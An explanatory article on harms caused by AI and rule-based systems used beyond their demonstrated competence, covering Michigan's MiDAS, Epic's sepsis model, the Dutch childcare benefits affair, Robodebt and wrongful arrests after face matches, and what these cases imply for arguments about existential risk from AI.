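# Harms from AI systems deployed beyond their competence, and what they show about existential risk

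## What does it mean to deploy an AI system beyond its competence?

People deploy an AI system beyond its competence when they use it for cases where nobody has shown that it makes few enough mistakes for the job. For example, Michigan's software for detecting unemployment fraud, MiDAS, wrongly flagged Brian Russell, and he had to file for bankruptcy with two young children to provide for. The state cleared him two years later. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a study of AI products that do not work, opens with his case.

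"AI" is a loose term here. The definition in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly rich countries.) A lot of what government agencies buy as AI is fairly simple, and some of it runs on hand-written rules, but this makes little difference to someone accused on the basis of its output.

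A narrow AI system is built or used for a single bounded task, such as matching faces or predicting which hospital patients will develop sepsis. A general model counts as narrow when it is used this way. ChatGPT will write about almost anything, but a lawyer who uses it to find precedents has put it in a narrow role, where all that matters is whether the precedents exist. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a lawyer in a case against Frontier Airlines who was sanctioned over ChatGPT's citation errors. Deployment means putting a system to work where its outputs affect real people, which includes a "pilot" on live benefit claims but not a laboratory test.

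A system's competence here means the range of inputs and conditions in which someone has shown that it meets the error rate its use requires. An untested system is therefore outside its competence, even if it happens to work well. The required error rate depends on the use. One wrong match in a hundred is a nuisance in software that sorts holiday photographs but a disaster in software that helps police decide whom to arrest. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, describes how a careful deployer sets target accuracy and failure thresholds before launch, tests the system against them, and keeps monitoring it once it is live.

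An ability failure, in which a system cannot do the job whatever its objective, differs from an alignment failure, in which it competently pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. MiDAS posed no such risk, but some writers see cases like Russell's as early, small versions of the failures that could make far more capable AI catastrophic. Others think these cases are evidence against existential risk from AI, or no evidence either way.

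### One face matcher, two settings

The accuracy of facial recognition depends on how the software is used. At a passport gate, the traveller stands still in good light and looks at the camera, and the software compares one new picture with the one in the passport. The task is harder when the same software has to search a police database for the face in a blurred still from a shop's ceiling camera.

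The picture is worse, and the software also makes far more comparisons. Suppose it wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. At the gate it makes one comparison per traveller, so a person carrying a stranger's passport has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through. A search of a million mugshots makes a million comparisons, which produces about ten false matches on average, even if police have never photographed the thief. The actual number will differ because blurring the image changes the error rate.

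Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" images in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, according to records that journalists obtained and that Raji and colleagues discuss. Other departments uploaded sketches and photographs of celebrities. None of this required anyone to alter the software. The users applied it to images outside the range in which it might have been adequate, and the designers had not stopped them with a warning or an error message.

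An AI system's competence depends on its setting. When police use a system to match images against a database, the setting includes the camera, the size of the database, and what the officer does with a match.

### Four families of failure

It is hard to write a single definition of a working AI product. Raji and colleagues try three. "Fit for its intended use" fails because some intended uses are impossible. "Performs as the vendor claims" lets the vendor set too low a standard. "Meets the expectations of everyone affected" is so broad that it includes the rest of AI ethics. They gave up on a definition and classified the failures instead.

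The team drew partly on a repository of over 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals had crowdsourced. They kept a case if the technology was supposed to be AI, machine learning or "data-driven", and if a failure of the technology itself had caused the reported harm. That left 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. They tagged each case with the element that had failed, merged and regrouped the tags into four families over several meetings, and then picked well-known examples to illustrate them.

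Impossible tasks are those that no system could do, however well built. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper in which they claimed to predict criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics answered that faces and criminality are plausibly linked only through society's biased use of the label "criminal", so a photograph could not reveal criminality. Other tasks are impossible because the necessary data isn't available. Software that forecasts crime needs accurate data on where crimes happen, but police records are only a proxy (a measurable stand-in), since they cover what people reported and what officers went looking for. Raji and colleagues concede that calling a task impossible can depend on contested philosophical claims, which makes the criticism awkward to use against a vendor.

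In an engineering failure, the task may be feasible, but the system was built badly. In 2011, Idaho set out to use a formula to calculate how much Medicaid assistance to give people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When some of them reported sudden, drastic cuts, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked how the formula worked and learned that it was a trade secret. A court eventually forced the state to disclose it. The designers had relied on historical records so full of errors that they had to throw out two-thirds of them before they began. Idaho had an appeals process, but the people who ran it thought they lacked the authority and expertise to question the system's results.

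Post-deployment failures appear only once a system meets conditions its developers did not plan for. Google's search engine used a language model that handled negation badly. When asked what to do during a seizure, it presented a list of things *not* to do as advice. The unsuitable police photographs in Las Vegas are another example, as are deliberate attacks, such as the 3D-printed masks people have used to fool face detectors.

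Communication failures occur when buyers get a false picture of what a product can do. In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California used Rekognition, Amazon's face matcher, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. It wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the wrong threshold (the confidence score above which the software reports a match) and said police should set it at 95 or 99 percent. But Amazon had used 80 or 85 percent in its own promotion, the advice to go higher was in manuals that users did not read, and at least one police client said it had not known that it needed to change the default.

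The families overlap. One could file Rekognition under engineering, since a dangerous default is a design choice. Separating the families is still useful because an engineering failure calls for repairs, while a product built for an impossible task should be taken off the market.

The taxonomy can't be used to estimate how often AI systems fail, though people sometimes read it that way. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group highly critical of the industry, cites the paper to support the claim that most rigorous research finds AI systems failing at basic tasks "in many cases". The paper's collection includes only failures, so it can't support a claim about what most research finds. It also stops in 2021, before chatbots were widely used, and leaves out harms that arose from the infrastructure or environment around a system.

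### What incident counts can and cannot establish

Two public records try to keep a running tally of AI harms, and both are growing fast.

The AI Incident Database indexes "harms or near harms realized in the real world" by deployed AI. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. Stanford HAI counted 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The pace has since increased again. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) covered 108 new entries for November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 for May to July. By mid-November 2026, the database's numbering had risen by another 210, to Incident 1828.

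The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is far bigger. It had about 19,660 entries on December 5, 2026, up from about 18,935 around November 10, or roughly 29 new entries a day. Editors don't try to keep up with that volume. Instead, a news service supplies articles from around the world, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and irrelevant material. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the reports.

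The OECD defines an AI "incident" as an event in which AI led to actual harm and a "hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to harm. The headline total in its monitor includes both. Ledford (2025) examined the monitor in August 2024 for *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* and found that a quarter of its entries were future threats. The newest entries include a speech in which the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned of catastrophic AI risks, and a warning from the investor Jaan Tallinn that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction. The monitor lists both as hazards. Citing its total as evidence that AI endangers humanity therefore means counting some warnings of that danger as evidence.

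Even among the real incidents, many don't involve a system deployed beyond its competence. Of the 148 entries from May to July 2026, Atherton put 27 under scams and fraud, 25 under political influence and 12 under synthetic sexual imagery. In most of those, the software did what its user wanted, so the harm came from misuse and had little to do with incompetence. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) similarly distinguishes incidents that stem from a system's limits, like a self-driving car missing a cyclist, from those that stem from technical advances, like convincing deepfakes. Reports of malicious use have grown the most, eightfold since 2022, so a rising total partly reflects improvements in AI.

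Nobody can turn these incident counts into a rate, because nobody knows how many times a day people use AI systems in ways that could hurt someone. Aviation authorities, by contrast, can divide accidents by flights. Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 55 percent between 2024 and 2025. If consequential uses of AI rose by more than that, each use became safer on average, and if they rose by less, each use became more dangerous. The OECD notes that incidents in its monitor have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share mostly reflects what newspapers choose to cover.

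Dependence on the press distorts the counts in other ways too. Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny and that published reports cover only a fraction of the harm people experience. So the counts probably exaggerate the rise in harm, and they certainly understate the total. Stanford HAI describes the coverage as skewed toward English-language media and high-visibility cases. An editor's interests also affect what gets counted. Atherton became interested in manipulated media around Kosovo's election and worked backward through the local press, but the resulting cluster of incidents isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is in Kosovo. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland that followed a facial recognition lead and dates from 2021.

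An incident count also doesn't measure how many people were hurt. A delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter this March is one entry, and so is the whole Michigan affair. The Michigan entry, Incident 373, has 14 press reports attached, including the Detroit Free Press' *Judge* (2021). Raji and colleagues put the number of false accusations at over 20,000, and IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* puts it at more than 34,000.

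The databases can establish that a kind of failure happens, and often how. For that purpose, one well-documented bankruptcy is more useful than a thousand headlines sorted by a language model. The argument about existential risk also requires this sort of evidence, because it depends on the causes of failures rather than their number. A more capable language model would probably read the word "not" correctly, but it is much less clear that greater capability would make a vendor candid or an appeals officer willing to overrule the machine. The view that such causes will persist as AI becomes more capable can be called the common-cause argument. It is disputed, and Raji and colleagues, who collected much of the evidence, regard fears of losing control of AI as extremely premature.

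The argument is that AI systems working beyond their competence are harming people now, and that the technical and institutional causes of those harms may persist in far more capable systems. If these causes do persist, the harms may be relevant to existential risk.

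## How can a system pass its tests and fail in use?

A system can pass its tests and fail in use when the tests differ from real use in a way that affects the result. The test data may contain information that nobody has when making the decision (leakage), or the cases may change after the test (distribution shift). The condition the system is meant to detect may be so rare that most of its alarms are false. Or someone may set the alarm threshold at the wrong level. All four problems occurred with the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn doctors that a patient was developing sepsis.

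Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, which developed the sepsis model, also sells the record-keeping software that more than half of US hospitals use. The first version, released in 2018, was a fairly simple formula. Every 15 or 20 minutes, it combined data from a patient's electronic record, such as vital signs, lab results and medication orders, into a score from 0 to 100. If the score reached the threshold chosen by the hospital, staff got an alert.

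### What outsiders found

Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This figure is the "area under the curve" (AUC), the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model against records of 38,455 stays in their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. They measured an AUC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

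An AUC gives little idea of what this was like for the staff, so it helps to turn the results into counts. For every 1,000 hospital stays, with alerts at a score of 6 or more, they come to:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of its alerts were correct, so staff had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

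Epic disputed the findings. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company's argument that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The study did find 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who hadn't received antibiotics in time. But the model flagged 6,971 stays, about 38 for each of those patients. Whether the alerts are worth using depends on how long it takes to check a patient and whether staff keep taking the alerts seriously when so few lead to such a patient.

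Singh conceded that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, while the Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies. So part of the gap between 0.63 and 0.83 comes from a disagreement about what the model should predict.

### Leakage

Epic's developers dated the onset of sepsis in each old record to the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. They also used antibiotic orders as an input to the model. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so in old records these orders often accompany sepsis. A model fitted to those records will use the orders to predict sepsis, and it will do well when tested on other old records. On the ward, however, the score rises after the doctor has prescribed the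 drug, so even a correct alert concerns a patient the doctor is already treating.

The live model could read antibiotic orders, but they arrived too late to be useful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, call the antibiotics "a feature from the future" in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but they aren't quite right to add that this input would be unavailable in deployment. The difference matters because engineers would soon notice a missing input, while a late one makes the system look accurate even on live data.

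In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the model depended on doctors already suspecting sepsis. They scored it three times on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, each time excluding more of its late predictions. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of suspicion.

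| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that a doctor suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9 percent of these stays, so an alert that came before the doctor suspected sepsis was about as informative as picking a patient at random, even though the product was meant to give early warning. Some of the decline may have occurred because a patient's record contains less information early on, which would make the task harder for any model.

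Epic rebuilt the model in 2022, with a newer definition of sepsis and an option for hospitals to retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this second version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 overall, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis. This improvement suggests that developers can largely repair this kind of leakage once somebody has found it. The model may still depend partly on doctors, though. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving out everything after the first lactate test lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, although a second measure of accuracy rose.

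Leakage is also common in science. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered reviews from 17 fields that had found such errors, affecting 329 papers. By May 2024, the project's Princeton University web page listed 648 papers in 30 fields. In one review of attempts to predict court decisions and other legal matters, 156 of 171 papers had problems. These totals aren't an error rate for all of machine learning, because people tend to write such reviews where they already suspect problems. Even careful researchers make these mistakes, and Narayanan reports having made several himself.

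The errors fall into three broad groups. Sometimes researchers let test data mix with the data they use to build the model. Sometimes they include an input that gives away the answer, as the antibiotics did. And sometimes they test on a different population from the one their claim is about.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers in leading journals had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so information about the test cases leaked into the training. Another used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found these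 errors without examining the code and data. A hospital that buys a proprietary model usually has only a description of the model and its reported results, so it could not detect errors like these.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. COVID-19 caused a sudden shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID case. The share of patients who set off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent. Total alerts rose by 43 percent, even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

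The study didn't measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the alerts were probably justified. But many hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial infections, and many of their patients now had a virus.

Most shifts are more ordinary than a pandemic. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) built their own sepsis model from Epic's published list of inputs, using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. The AUC was 0.787 when they mixed all the years together and tested on a random portion, as developers commonly do. It fell to 0.525, hardly better than guessing, when they trained the model on records from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on those from 2017 to 2019.

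Most of the fall came from a change in diagnosis codes. The hospital adopted a new set in October 2015, and a model trained on the old ones couldn't interpret them. Without any diagnosis codes, the model scored 0.671 in the final years. The codes had barely helped in the first place, since removing them lowered the mixed-year score only from 0.787 to 0.783. The model was a replica, and a real hospital could have retrained its own, so the figures can't be read as Epic's. They do show how a standard test can hide a problem. A random sample from every year contains both sets of codes, so the test never includes a change the model hasn't already seen.

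A model can do worse in use even when the hospital and its patients stay much the same. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles and Oh, 2021) compared how a model for predicting hospital infections performed on stored records and in live use a year later. It did slightly worse in live use, mainly because the live system retrieved and processed the data differently. Changes in patients and care mattered less.

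A system's accuracy can also depend on where it is used. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals covering more than 800,000 patient visits. The first version of the model did worse at the hospitals that could have used the most help, those where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

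### Base rates

A base rate is how common the thing being predicted is among the cases examined. It strongly affects how many alarms are false, and people find this unintuitive.

In the first Michigan study, the model flagged 33 percent of patients with sepsis and 17 percent of patients without it. Those without it outnumbered the others by about 14 to 1, so 17 percent of them made a much bigger group. Now suppose someone tests the same model on 500 patients with sepsis and 500 without. It flags 165 of the first group and 85 of the second, so two-thirds of its alerts are right instead of 12 percent. The model hasn't changed at all. In general, if *h* is the share of real cases the system flags, *f* the share of other cases it flags, and *b* the base rate, then:

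share of alerts that are right = (*h* × *b*) / (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The AUC doesn't depend on *b*, so a model can have a higher AUC at one site than at another even though a smaller share of its alerts are right. In the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues, the threshold in each health system was set so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUC was 0.92 and 20 percent of alerts were right. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was 0.85 but 26 percent of alerts were right, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

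The effect is more extreme when police search for one person in a huge database. Suppose a vendor truthfully says that its face matcher is right 99.99 percent of the time when it compares two strangers, which means it wrongly matches them once in 10,000 comparisons. If an officer uses it to search 10 million photographs, it will return about 1,000 innocent people. If the culprit is in the database and the software finds them too, a person picked at random from the results has about a 1 in 1,001 chance of being guilty. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone in the results is innocent.

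A matcher a hundred times better would still return ten innocent people. In practice an officer may look at only the few highest-scoring faces, which helps if the picture is good enough to put the culprit near the top. Checking those faces by eye helps less, because the software has picked out people who look like the suspect, and some officers have gone on to arrest the wrong person.

### Thresholds

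A system with a lower threshold finds more real cases and raises more false alarms. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which varies from one user to another.

Amazon's Rekognition falsely matched 28 members of Congress with arrest photographs when the ACLU tested it in 2018 at its default threshold of 80 percent. The ACLU compared all 535 members with 25,000 public arrest photographs (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). Roughly one in 480,000 of the more than 13 million comparisons gave a false match, but one member in 19 was wrongly matched with someone who had been arrested. People of colour made up about 20 percent of Congress and nearly 40 percent of the false matches, so the risk from a single default setting may also fall unevenly.

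In Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), an Amazon spokesperson called an 80 percent confidence threshold acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but too low for identifying people in police work. Amazon repeated the test with a higher threshold and a larger set of photographs and reported no misidentifications. This is a fair defence of the software, but it omits that a higher threshold will make the software miss more genuine matches, especially in bad photographs. An officer with a blurred picture and no other leads has an obvious reason to lower the threshold again.

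Epic made a similar defence. It said that the Michigan researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ordinary doctors and nurses should use a higher one. The threshold was 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have produced fewer than 159 false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than 44 cases. More importantly, the AUC covers every possible threshold, so if a model ranks patients no better than chance before treatment begins, changing the threshold won't fix it.

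The second version ranks patients well enough that the choice of threshold matters a great deal. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught less than 60 percent of cases, and nothing on the screen would have shown the shortfall.

### How the scoring method changes the result

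The same software can get very different results on the same patients depending on how researchers score its predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they scored it once per stay, which is the usual method, it had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one. Scoring its predictions hour by hour lowered the AUC to 0.62 and raised the number of false alerts per true one to 24.

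The usual method of testing a sepsis model overstates its performance. For a patient who develops sepsis, the tester takes the highest score from the eight hours beforehand and ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, the tester takes the highest score from the whole stay. But nobody on the ward knows when those eight hours have started, so the test relies on information that staff don't have at the time. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm about them.

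Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later, useful one. Their figures are probably pessimistic, since they used the version that had not been retrained on local patients. Dutta and colleagues used a retrained version in another Massachusetts hospital group and got 0.84 when they scored individual predictions. They also found that the score per stay ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Accurate scores for this product can therefore differ widely depending on how it is tested.

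General AI models have a similar problem. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this was weak evidence about whether it could practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge and a lawyer's harder work can't be marked against an answer key. They call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Newer models are far stronger, but the exam still differs from the job in the same ways. Narayanan and Kapoor propose building the actual product and testing it with professionals in realistic conditions.

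The sepsis researchers have partly done this by testing on live data in several hospitals. But Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether fewer patients die when a hospital uses the second version, and they say that someone still needs to. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

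## What happened when officials relied on software to accuse people?

Officials who relied on software to accuse people accused large numbers who had done nothing wrong, and usually stopped only after a lawsuit or public inquiry. A false fraud alert can do more harm than a false sepsis alert, which takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time. Officials often treated a fraud alert as proof of guilt and left the accused person to disprove it, so a false one can cost someone their savings.

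The four best-known government cases come from Michigan, the Netherlands, Britain and Australia. The Dutch and British systems learned from data, while those in Michigan and Australia followed simple rules that people had written. The Australian rule involved little more than division.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with their employers' and treated mismatches as possible fraud. Employers reported pay by the quarter and claimants by the week, and people who later sued said the software created false mismatches by spreading a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would then appear to have hidden income in March.

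MiDAS next sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency reading the file. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. Someone should have called the employer first, because a mismatch between two sets of records is poor evidence that anyone lied.

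The agency stopped issuing fully automatic findings in 2015, after claimants sued. It then reviewed 22,427 of them and reversed 93 percent, which is consistent with Raji and colleagues' figure of over 20,000 false flags. It also reviewed about 31,000 cases in which staff had played some part, and reversed 44 percent. The higher figure sometimes cited, more than 34,000, combines the reversals from both groups. Staff involvement seems to have helped, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the fraud findings reviewed were wrong.

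Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022, nine years after the first accusations, the state's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to give each childcare benefit application a risk score. The model was trained on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff examined the new applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they got no explanation of the score, so they had to look for a problem without knowing what had raised suspicion.

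At best, a model like this is fit for deciding which files to read first. The damage came from what officials did after a high score. They read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small error, such as a missing signature or a contribution they had not fully paid, and the bills often ran to tens of thousands of euros. They also classed many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from repaying in affordable instalments.

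The model had no part in some of the worst episodes. A fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same suspect childminding agency, on the working assumption that 80 percent of them were cheating. So it is wrong to blame the Dutch affair entirely on an algorithm, as people sometimes do. Nobody has worked out what share of the victims the model selected.

The Dutch government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Authorities took more than 1,600 children from affected families into care between 2015 and 2021, although Statistics Netherlands did not find that this happened more often than in comparable families.

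A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020, in *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament, which had wanted a tough law, and the administrative courts, which had upheld the harsh reading of it until 2019. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority found that the use of nationality in the risk model was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related violations. Many parents were still waiting for compensation years after the resignation.

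### Britain's cancelled student visas

In February 2014 the BBC's *Panorama* programme showed stand-ins sitting English tests in place of foreign students who had to pass to renew their visas. The tests belonged to Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, asked ETS how far the cheating had spread.

ETS ran recordings of the spoken part of each test through voice recognition software, which looked for the same voice on tests that different candidates had supposedly taken. Two trained listeners then checked each match the software found, and ETS classed the test as invalid if both agreed. Of 58,459 tests, it judged 58 percent invalid and another 39 percent questionable, often because of where the candidate had sat the test. It raised no concerns about the remaining 3 percent.

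There was certainly a lot of cheating, and courts convicted some of the organisers, but the number of innocent people among the accused is much harder to establish. ETS had tried the software on recordings from another of its tests and measured an error rate below 2 percent. An expert witness for the Home Office estimated that the full process would wrongly accuse well under 1 percent, if the trial results carried over to these recordings. With this many tests, even 1 percent could mean hundreds of innocent people. The estimate also leaves out clerical mistakes. If a test centre had filed a recording under the wrong name, officials would accuse the wrong student even if the software matched the voice correctly.

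The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported in 2019 that the Home Office had begun cancelling visas without first establishing whether ETS had misidentified anyone. By the time of the report, officials had forcibly removed about 2,500 people, and some 7,200 more had left after the Home Office warned them. Accused students had brought about 12,500 appeals and won about 3,600. Some won on human rights grounds, and others left the country without appealing, so the number of successful appeals doesn't show how many students were innocent.

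Judges have disagreed about the evidence. In 2016 a tribunal listed "multiple frailties and shortcomings" in the Home Office's case and found that the two students before it had not cheated. In 2022 the same tribunal, with more evidence, held that an ETS match was more than enough to require an answer from the student. Unlike in Michigan, nobody has shown that most of the accusations were false. The complaint that the Home Office punished people before testing the evidence is better supported. Some students were still fighting their cases eight years later.

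### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme later known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments. Benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office supplied annual earnings, so the welfare agency's software divided them by 26 and compared the result with what the person had declared.

Suppose a student earns nothing from July to December, claims benefits, and then finds a job that pays A$26,000 between January and June. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight. The student therefore appears to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, even though every declaration was correct. Averaging works when pay is steady, but people who claim benefits for part of a year usually do so because their pay changed.

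The agency had long used mismatches with tax records to choose about 20,000 cases a year for its staff to investigate, and the staff could ask employers for details. This was roughly what the data was fit for. Under Robodebt, the agency started up to 20,000 cases a week and told people to find payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, it often used the average to calculate the debt.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow this, but the government continued until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It began refunding them in 2020 and agreed in 2025 to pay A$475 million more in compensation. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of Australian public inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them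 for debts. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt probably didn't involve AI, although people often cite it as an AI disaster. Dividing by 26 takes none of the inference that the OECD's definition of AI requires, so the case can't show how learned models fail. Unlike Robodebt's flaw, which was obvious to anyone who understood the calculation, a flaw in a learned model may be invisible even to the people who built it.

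In the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government used simple division to do much the same thing as the Dutch government did with a learned model. Both governments made people prove their innocence, and both carried on after internal warnings. Since the harm was so similar with and without machine learning, machine learning probably wasn't its main cause. This supports the institutional half of the common-cause argument but not the technical half. A more accurate model would have produced fewer false debts, but officials who disregarded legal advice about easily checked arithmetic might well disregard a warning about a model that nobody can inspect.

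### Wrongful arrests after face recognition

Police departments commonly tell officers to treat a face match as a lead and to look for other evidence before arresting anyone. In most of the known wrongful arrests, officers seem not to have looked for other evidence.

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent about six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes her $10 million lawsuit against the city of Fargo and one of its detectives. According to the complaint, a woman had used a fake ID at several banks, and an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the ID photo through face recognition software, which returned a photo of Lipps from social media. The complaint says the Fargo detective then obtained a warrant, although Lipps had never been to North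 Dakota and differed from the woman on the banks' cameras in build, facial features and tattoos. Police arrested her in July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children.

Prosecutors dropped the charges after she and her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home and her car. The face match doesn't account for all of the delay, because for several of those months Tennessee was also holding her over alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. No court has yet decided whether the Fargo police broke the law. If the complaint is right about the fake ID, even a perfect matcher could have led the police to the wrong woman, because the photograph on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it.

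Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on November 6, 2026. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

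That is a ruling on the law. The facts, including the claim that Kilmer relied on the match alone, remain allegations. The decision doesn't bind other courts, though it may influence them. For now, it denies Kilmer the immunity that often protects American officials from such suits. The judge also saw good reason to think that no one would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Judges who approve warrants are supposed to catch weak evidence, but they can't if the application leaves out where the identification came from.

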